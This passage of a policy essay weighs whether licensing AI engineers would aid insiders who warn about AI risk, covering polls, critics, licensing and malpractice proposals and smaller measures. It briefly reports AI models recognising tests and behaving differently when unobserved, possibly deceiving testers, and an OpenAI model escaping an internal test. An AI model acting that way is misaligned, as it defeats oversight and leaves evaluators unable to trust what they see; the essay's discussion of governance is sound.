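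An AP-NORC poll in October found that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Respondents might have formed these views by listening to Coxon, losing work to a chatbot or watching *Terminator*, which one interviewee mentioned.

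### Would a profession have answered the critics?

No prominent critic seems to have objected that Coxon lacked a licence or a profession. Critics attacked AI warnings on other grounds, and a profession would have helped answer some of these criticisms more than others.

Sceptics have long suspected that AI companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon said his warning was not a marketing stunt. A licence would have done little to support this, because a licensed employee still depends on the company for a salary. His resignation and his decision to give up his shares were better evidence. Hubinger and Marks still worked for Anthropic, so an independent inquiry into what they had seen there would have helped them more than him.

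**Political motives.** President Trump said there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. The investor David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, told the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that they could slow down without anyone's permission if their models scared them. If they didn't, he wrote, people would see their calls for regulation as an "election-season psyop" or a bid for "regulatory capture", in which companies get rules that suit them.

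Sacks had a point about chief executives, who control how fast their companies move, though each could reasonably fear that rivals would carry on. The same challenge has little force against an ordinary researcher, who can't stop a company's work, and none against Coxon, who had stopped doing that work. A profession might even make the accusation of regulatory capture worse, because critics could also direct it at a society of AI engineers that called for strict rules if its members stood to earn a living from applying them.

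On 5 October Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican, wrote to Amodei about Anthropic's coming share sale. He asked how the company could invite Americans to invest in it while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. Investors were then discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, according to Stan (2026), *‘Panic-inducing’*. Moreno's question is fair, but Anthropic might be wrong to sell the shares rather than wrong about the danger.

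A code could help here if it required researchers to declare their shares whenever they spoke publicly about their employer, so that listeners could take them into account. But Coxon had already given up his shares, and Moreno still cited him, along with Hubinger, in a letter accusing Amodei of alarmism. Moreno treated a man who had resigned in protest as part of the problem with the company's message. This may be the best sign in either case that AI insiders lose something by having no institution of their own. If Coxon had spoken as a member of an independent body, Moreno might have found it harder to group him with Amodei. It might also have made no difference, since Amodei had said he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed.

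**Speculation.** The anonymous Democrat told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility. Of these attacks, this one bears most directly on whether the warning is true. A licence would not answer this attack, because licensing boards test established knowledge and there is no established way to predict the end of the world.

According to Stan, Hubinger thinks the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years is above 10%. Inez Austin, the engineer at the Hanford nuclear site, also estimated the chance of an accident at about one in ten, but she was talking about particular tanks whose contents scientists were about to study. An engineering society could have examined her figure, but it could do less with Hubinger's unless it broke the prediction into parts that somebody can check. One such part is a warning from Dan Selsam, an OpenAI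 researcher, that models are getting so good at recognising tests that evaluators can't see how they behave when they think nobody is watching. A panel with access to the models could investigate that claim and might find it wrong.

OpenAI accused Korbak, Wang and Balesni of breach of confidence, and a profession could have helped more with this charge than with any other. An ethics code could state what a safety researcher may share with an outside evaluator, so that neither the company nor the researcher had to guess. A society could also have looked at the policies and messages, heard both sides and published its findings. Its support would have been credible because it might well have found against one or more of the three. But OpenAI could have refused to cooperate, as BART's managers did when they would not meet the engineers' society.

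A licence alone would therefore have countered almost none of these attacks. Independent inquiries would have countered more, but mostly by producing new evidence, so there is little support here for the claim that insiders are believed less merely because they lack professional standing.

### Other reasons for belief and doubt

Whether people believe AI insiders depends a good deal on the strength of the evidence, and not only on credentials. Someone who finds the case that AI could cause extinction weak will also doubt a licensed engineer who makes it. Grace Pierce's medical training didn't win her the dispute over saccharin either.

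Belief may also have been high because leading AI executives agreed, whereas Thiokol's managers had argued that the O-rings would hold. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Elon Musk replied that he was right, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that companies should slow the pace of progress, though not stop it. People who had heard from all three had less need for a professional society to vouch for a researcher who had spent four months at Anthropic. Amodei published his essay just before Politico's pollsters began their work, so the poll cannot separate his influence from Coxon's.

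Hubinger and Marks's agreement with Coxon is stronger evidence of what Anthropic's staff believe than of whether AI will kill everyone. They had seen Anthropic's work for themselves, so they could have contradicted him if he had misdescribed what its staff believe. But people who already worry about this risk may be more likely to take jobs at Anthropic, and colleagues there may share the same arguments and mistakes.

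Famous scientists can also make insiders more credible by endorsing their appeals, as Geoffrey Hinton did with the 2024 right-to-warn letter. A senator who has heard a Nobel laureate express similar fears may find an unknown researcher less eccentric. But Hinton's reputation doesn't help anyone determine whether Korbak sent METR something he shouldn't have.

Many people were also afraid of AI before they had heard of Coxon. In October 2025, 53% of the 1,770 adults surveyed by Yahoo News and YouGov thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of AI, half of Americans thought advanced AI was very likely to cause significant harm if companies developed it without proper safeguards.

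Other pollsters got much lower figures. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The gap between 53% and 27% probably reflects differences in wording and sampling more than any fall in public fear. Subtracting one of the earlier figures from Politico's 63% therefore wouldn't measure Coxon's effect. Quinnipiac did repeat a question, and found that the share of people who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives hardly changed between March and September.

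Jain also reports that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. Hashim and colleagues report that AI ranked 22nd among voters' concerns even after Coxon's posts. For an insider who wants the government to act, disbelief may therefore be a smaller obstacle than voters who believe her but vote on other issues.

These explanations make it hard to tell whether AI insiders are believed less because they lack a profession. Agreement from company heads and earlier public fear might have hidden a real deficit. People might also doubt anybody who predicted extinction, which could be mistaken for an effect of lacking a profession. Researchers could separate these effects by giving participants warnings about a lift brake and an AI model, and varying whether the speaker had a licence. If the licence increased belief in both warnings by about the same amount, AI insiders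 would have a real deficit. If it increased belief only in the brake warning, the subject of the AI warning would be the problem.

### Legitimacy and protection

The two cases suggest that lacking a profession hurts AI insiders' legitimacy and protection more than their credibility. Even so, few people questioned Coxon's right to resign and say why, and elected officials invited him to say more. He also had no job left to protect, though he had given up his shares for that freedom.

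Korbak, Wang and Balesni had much more to lose, because they were still trying to do safety work inside a company. OpenAI wrote the rules for their conduct and also judged whether they had followed them. Under an independent code, they could at least have appealed to a standard their employer hadn't written. They might still have lost, since every engineering and computing code also expects members to respect confidential information.

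A professional code might not have saved their jobs either. The BART engineers' codes supported them, but BART fired them anyway. California's new law protects some AI employees who report dangers, but an employer can always say it dismissed someone for another reason, as OpenAI did. The employee then has to dispute that reason, and for that she needs documents, witnesses and probably a lawyer more than a reputation for good judgement.

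In October, New York's council was considering a bill that would give whistleblowers a share of the fines that AI companies paid after reported violations. The money could protect whistleblowers by supporting those who had lost their salaries. It might also make them less credible, because people trust a whistleblower's motives less when she stands to gain, but most dissenters who need the income would probably accept that.

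The three researchers feared most for the people still at OpenAI. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the dismissals had made former coworkers afraid to speak. Wang said the message to staff was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be fired next. OpenAI rejects that reading. But it has not said publicly what the three did, so its staff might draw the same conclusion even if the company had good reasons to fire them. Polls about whether people believe AI insiders don't measure how many employees keep quiet for this reason.

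## Would turning AI engineering into a profession help its dissenters?

Licensing could give some AI engineers a strong reason to refuse an order, but it would take years to set up and might not cover the safety researchers who are most likely to object. Several smaller measures could help sooner and would deal more directly with disputes like the one between OpenAI and the three researchers it dismissed.

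### Sharma's proposal

The Fordham law professor Chinmayi Sharma (2025), in *AI’s Hippocratic Oath*, wants to make AI engineering a licensed profession like medicine. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence from a new federal board. Academic researchers and open-source developers would not need one, just as a physician who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. The board would decide which tasks count as AI engineering. Sharma thinks training a model must count, but leaves open whether compiling the data or testing the model should.

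The board and the professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards for different uses of AI. Sharma points to the manual American psychiatrists use to diagnose mental disorders, which thousands of experts spent six years producing. Disciplinary tribunals would hear complaints from colleagues and the public, and could fine engineers, restrict their work or revoke their licences.

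People harmed by an AI product could also sue the engineer for malpractice, even if they had no contract with her. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury asks whether the defendant took reasonable care, and it can decide that a whole industry's usual practice was careless. In a malpractice case, under what lawyers call the customary care standard, the jury asks only whether the engineer followed a practice that her profession accepts.

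Suppose an engineer builds a tool to find tumours in scans, and it misses many because she tested it on the scans she had used to train it. If the profession's standards require testing on fresh scans, she has committed malpractice, even if her manager told her to save time. It would not be malpractice if the profession accepted two ways of testing and she chose the less popular one.

Sharma expects this threat to strengthen engineers against their employers. Filled out a little, the argument runs as follows.

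1. The profession adopts a standard, such as the one about fresh scans.
2. An engineer who breaks it may lose her licence and have to pay damages.
3. So if her manager tells her to skip the test, she can refuse on the ground that he is asking her to commit malpractice.
4. He can't easily give the job to someone else, because any other licensed engineer would run the same risk.
5. The company probably pays for its engineers' malpractice insurance, so it has its own reason not to give the order.

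The third step would give her much more legitimacy. Her manager could still fire her and blame her attitude, as the University of New Orleans did with David Monts. But in some states she could sue if she were fired for following a government board's rule, as the accountant Diana Mariani did.

The argument also works only if a standard already forbids what the manager wants. In Sharma's example, Meta could not make its engineers openly release highly capable models if the profession banned its members from doing so. The profession would first have to agree on that ban, and AI researchers have argued about open models for years.

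A rule about final approval may be the part of the proposal that helps dissenters most. In 1981 two walkways collapsed in a Kansas City hotel and killed 114 people. The American Society of Civil Engineers held that the engineer who put his seal on the final design was responsible for all of it, including parts he had left to others. Sharma suggests that whoever gives final approval to an AI product should likewise be responsible for everything from the training data to the safety tests.

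This rule would give AI a version of the engineer's seal. The person signing would usually be a senior manager, like Robert Lund at Thiokol, rather than the engineer who found the problem. Still, the engineer would know whom to persuade, and the manager could lose their licence. Lund might have found it harder to decide as a manager rather than as an engineer if he had needed to sign for the O-rings himself.

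### The case in 2026

In *To Ensure AI Safety, a Hippocratic ‘Oath’ for Developers* (October 2026), Gosier asked Sharma what would change if AI engineering became a profession. She answered that engineers could "dissent from a top-down order without having to resign", and that an association would set standards, investigate misconduct and protect its members. She also called the idea "not a quick fix". A licensing law would not be enough, because the engineers who build AI first need ways to meet, share information and learn from one another.

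An association's job of investigating its members can conflict with its job of protecting them. IEEE gave both jobs to one committee in 1978, and twenty years later only the disciplinary one remained. A new association would do better to separate the two jobs from the start.

Two weeks before that interview, BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, had made a similar call. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a speech by BCS deputy president Emma Logan at a conference in Edinburgh on 24 September. Logan compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, where society built qualifications, codes and oversight after learning what happens without them. In a BCS survey, four out of five members said they wanted recognised ethics training or certification.

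Logan was mainly concerned with AI assurance, the work of checking whether a system is safe enough to buy or use. BCS leads a government consortium that is trying to lay the foundations of a profession in this field. She said that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision "even if doing so is awkward". Making this a written duty would give dissenters more legitimacy, but a certificate in ethics would not provide them with an income. The plan could also make dissenters more credible, because trained assessors who don't work for the developer could check their claims.

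### The software engineering licence

Texas tried licensing software engineers a generation earlier. In June 1998 its engineering board recognised software engineering as a discipline in which people could be licensed. It hoped to improve both software and the education of the people who write it.

ACM's council declared in May 1999 that licensing was premature and would not make software more reliable. In June 2000 ACM withdrew from a joint committee with IEEE's computer society, because it thought the committee had become too closely tied to the Texas effort. An ACM task force on safety-critical software also came out against licensing, unanimously. Its chairs, Knight and Leveson (2002), in *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, gave several reasons:

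- Candidates would have to pass a general engineering exam that covered subjects such as chemistry, fluid mechanics and thermodynamics, which would leave them less time for computer science.
- Experts had not agreed on what someone must know to write safety-critical software. Multiple-choice questions could hardly test it anyway, and the examiners took about three years to update an exam.
- Almost everyone who writes such software works for a company or the government, and so would be exempt.
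- Licensed engineers could face malpractice suits, and over time juries and insurers might come to decide what counts as good engineering.

Kennedy and Vardi (2002) report in *A Rice University Perspective on Software Engineering Licensing* that the Texas licence had practically no effect in its first four years. They had been sceptical from the start, but their evidence is hard to dismiss. None of their students had asked about licensing, and former students in the Texas software industry hardly knew it existed. The main change at Rice was renaming the software engineering course "software construction".

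Supporters kept trying, and ten state boards backed a national exam, according to C+S Engineer's *NCEES approves new P.E. exam in software engineering*. Candidates first took it in 2013. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) lists NSPE, two IEEE bodies and the Texas board among the exam's developers. The first five annual sittings attracted 81 candidates, or about 16 a year. Another 19 people registered for April 2018, but by then NCEES had decided to drop the exam after April 2019.

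IEEE-USA blamed the shortage of candidates partly on the general engineering exam, as the ACM task force had predicted. It added that those who could pass that exam could take the computer engineering exam instead. But few people take the computer engineering exam either, so the content of the exams can't be the whole explanation. Software engineers could do almost any job without a licence, so they had little reason to study for one.

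Sharma's proposed licence would avoid this problem by being compulsory for commercial work. But manufacturers accepted engineering licences only after winning exemptions for their own staff, and AI companies would probably ask for the same exemptions. If Congress agreed, the licence would cover a few consultants and hardly anyone who trains a frontier model.

### Choi's alternative

Bryan Choi, who teaches law and computer science at Ohio State University, would start with the courts instead of a licensing board. American courts have refused to treat software developers as professionals. In the leading 1992 case, a federal judge said developers lacked the features of a profession, including a licence and a way to discipline members. Sharma concludes that AI engineers need a licence before courts will apply the customary care standard to them.

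Choi (2021), in *Software Professionals, Malpractice Law, and Codes of Ethics*, thinks the judge was looking for the wrong things. Early sociologists drew up that list of features by describing "gentlemanly" occupations such as medicine and law. Choi would have courts look at the work instead, and apply customary care when three conditions hold:

- Bad outcomes are inevitable, even for competent people.
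- They happen because the science is uncertain, so experts can reasonably disagree about what to do.
- Society needs the work done anyway.

Surgeons meet all three conditions, but electricians don't, because they largely agree on how to wire a house safely. Tiger keepers don't meet the third, because society could manage without them.

Choi thinks software developers qualify as professionals even without a licence. He also thinks legal recognition should come before ethics codes, whereas computing societies write codes in the hope of winning recognition. If courts recognised the profession first, they would judge malpractice cases by its customs, and an ethics code that reflected those customs would carry legal weight.

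AI is a harder case. Choi (2024) argued in *AI Malpractice* that training a neural network involves fewer human design decisions than writing ordinary software, so experts may eventually agree on standards that a jury could apply. For now, many of those decisions rest on trial and error, and the possible harms are serious. But he did not think society depended on AI services yet. Until it did, he favoured strict liability, under which developers would pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. American law treated early aircraft in much the same way.

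Many more people and businesses rely on AI now than in early 2024, so Choi's third condition is closer to being met, but that doesn't settle what would help a dissenter. Under strict liability, she could tell her managers that the company will have to pay if the model hurts someone, even if it followed industry practice. This argument is good for ordinary accidents but weaker for a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth, and it doesn't protect her job in either case.

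Customary care could help or hurt a dissenting engineer. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, notes that customary care would give AI ethics principles new legal force, which would strengthen people who push for better design. But dissenters often object to something the whole field does. Suppose every large developer tests new models for two weeks, and an engineer thinks this is reckless. Under customary care, the two-week custom would protect her managers in court, whereas under ordinary negligence a jury could agree with her. Thiokol and NASA had made a custom of flying with damaged O-rings, and requiring a court to respect that custom would not have made the shuttle programme safer.

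### Can anyone define competent practice?

In *Licensing AI Engineers*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) doubted that Sharma's plan was feasible at the time. The most obvious difficulty is that a board can't test for competence until experts agree on what it is. This is partly why Choi was wary of a professional standard for AI.

Sharma replies that immaturity is a reason to organise a profession, because organising makes members work out standards. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing why they work. A profession can also ban the worst practices before it knows the best ones. She cites a review of 62 AI models meant to detect COVID-19 or predict its course from chest images that found none fit for clinical use. Many tools of this kind had basic errors in training or testing, and hospitals were already using some of them.

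This reply is convincing about basic errors. A board could already write a rule about testing on fresh scans. But it couldn't yet say what evidence would show that a frontier model won't deceive the people testing it, which is closer to what worried the OpenAI researchers. A dissenter with that kind of worry would probably find nothing in the standards that applied.

### Would the right people have licences?

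Sharma's exemption for research may be a bigger problem for dissenters. The exemption makes sense for a university laboratory, but the leading AI companies also do research, and some of the danger arises before a product exists. The OpenAI model that reached Hugging Face's systems, for example, escaped from an internal test.

Jacob Coxon and the three people OpenAI dismissed were researchers, and it is unclear whether any of them would have needed a licence. If they didn't need one, they would have had no new duty to cite and no licence to put at risk. They might have been worse off than they are now, because the company could have pointed out that its licensed engineers were satisfied.

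The board could fix this by requiring a licence for anyone who tests or approves a powerful model inside a company, whether or not the company plans to sell it. This would cover the people most likely to notice a danger. The board would also have to decide which of a laboratory's hundreds of experiments require a licence. The ACM task force faced a similar question when it wondered whether someone who uses a spreadsheet is practising software engineering.

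### Who would control the board?

A few large companies employ many of the people who know enough to write AI standards. These companies could push for rules that only a large company can afford to follow, or for lax rules that let them describe a risky model as professionally approved. Sharma makes a similar criticism of ordinary regulation, and concedes that professions have a similar problem. Medical boards often lack staff and money, and critics say their discipline is slow, secretive and too lenient.

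Her remedies are to give the board equal numbers of practising AI engineers and outsiders, fund it properly, open its procedures to the public and perhaps let the Federal Trade Commission enforce the standards. She also argues that licensing would loosen the large companies' hold on staff, because a licence belongs to the engineer, who can take it to a rival or start a company.

Outside members would probably help most with disciplinary cases, which often concern whether somebody lied or cut corners. They would have to rely on experts for technical standards, and most of those experts would have worked for the companies. Pressure from members with a stake in the contractors apparently ended the California society's work on BART, and the AI industry is more concentrated than railway engineering was.

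Licensing could also hurt critics outside the profession. Engineering boards have already pursued people for writing about traffic lights and testifying about a drainpipe, and an AI company could complain to a board about an unlicensed critic. Kennedy and Vardi feared that licensing consultants would stop companies from getting advice from leading researchers who didn't have a licence. Congress could prevent much of this by stating in the law that research, criticism and testimony are not the practice of AI engineering, but listeners could still take unlicensed critics less seriously.

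### What about other countries?

Sharma told Gosier that the United States would not slow its AI development unless competing countries agreed to do the same, because Chinese companies were producing comparably powerful models. She was answering a question about a slowdown, not about licences. But licensed engineers who could refuse to release a model would sometimes slow their company down, and a manager could respond to a refusal by saying that a rival abroad will release its own model anyway.

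This is a poor reply for most products. A hospital gains nothing by getting a faulty tumour detector before a hospital in Shanghai does, and American law could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold in the country, wherever it was built. The reply is stronger for the most powerful models, which a foreign government might use regardless of American sales law. But a manager can already give the same reply to an unlicensed engineer. It is an argument against caution in general, and no particular reason to leave AI engineers without a profession.

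### Smaller measures

Licensing is one of several ways to supply what dissenters lack. Knight and Leveson's task force preferred a mix of other measures for software, including independent inspection of products, better education and pressure from insurers. Four measures would help AI dissenters more specifically, and none needs a licensing board.

| Measure | Legitimacy | Credibility | Protection |
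|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory licence | Strong if a standard forbids the order | Some evidence of general competence | Some, through the courts |
| Society with an independent inquiry panel | Some, if it also examines her conduct | Strong, if it is free to disagree with her | Little, unless the employer fears its findings |
| Legal defence fund | Little | Almost none | Pays for a lawyer but can't restore a job |
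| Published duty to report | Strong | None by itself | Little, unless it has the force of law |
| Rules for talking to outside evaluators | Strong for anything the rules allow | Indirect, because evaluators can check her evidence | Fair, if the employer has agreed to them |

An inquiry panel would be the best source of credibility, but it would need access to the model and skilled people with no stake in the company. A company could refuse access, so the panel should get companies to agree to grant it before any dispute begins. The panel would also need days or weeks to investigate. Boisjoly had one evening, so a panel could have helped him only if he had gone to it the previous summer.

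A defence fund would be easier to set up, and might have let the BART engineers continue their lawsuit until a judgment. Supporting ten people a year at $300,000 each would cost $3 million a year, or $100 from each of 30,000 members. The fund should not take money from AI companies, and its rules should make it hard for later leaders to close it, since IEEE shut its ethics hotline after about a year.

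ACM and AAAI could make their vague duty to report more specific just by changing their codes. A clearer rule might cover a researcher who finds that a model has crossed a danger threshold in her company's own safety framework. If her managers decided to release it anyway, she would have to object in writing to the board, and then to a named public authority if the board did nothing within a week. Mittelstadt's evidence suggests that such a rule would have little effect on behaviour unless companies also adopted and enforced it. It might still help a researcher who already wanted to speak up, because she could show that she had followed a procedure and was not just carrying on a quarrel.

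Rules for talking to evaluators would most directly address disputes like Tomek Korbak's with OpenAI over METR. A company and an evaluator could agree in advance on a short list of what staff may share, such as test results and incident logs, and what they may not, such as users' private data. If something isn't on the list, a named person would have to decide within two days whether staff may share it. The company would promise not to punish anyone for sharing what the list allows.

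OpenAI might still have dismissed Korbak under such rules, and it might have been right to. But he, the company and anyone they asked to judge between them could have compared what he sent with what the list allowed. Clear rules would also help the employer, which could show, without publishing the confidential material, that an employee had broken one.

These rules and the reporting duty could be ready within months, while Sharma expects a full profession to take years. Starting with the rules and the duty would also fit her view that professions grow out of engineers meeting and sharing what they know. If Congress later created a licensing board, the board would have some tested standards to adopt. Companies would have to agree to the evaluator rules, and some might refuse. An evaluator could decline to work with those companies, or publish their refusal alongside its results.
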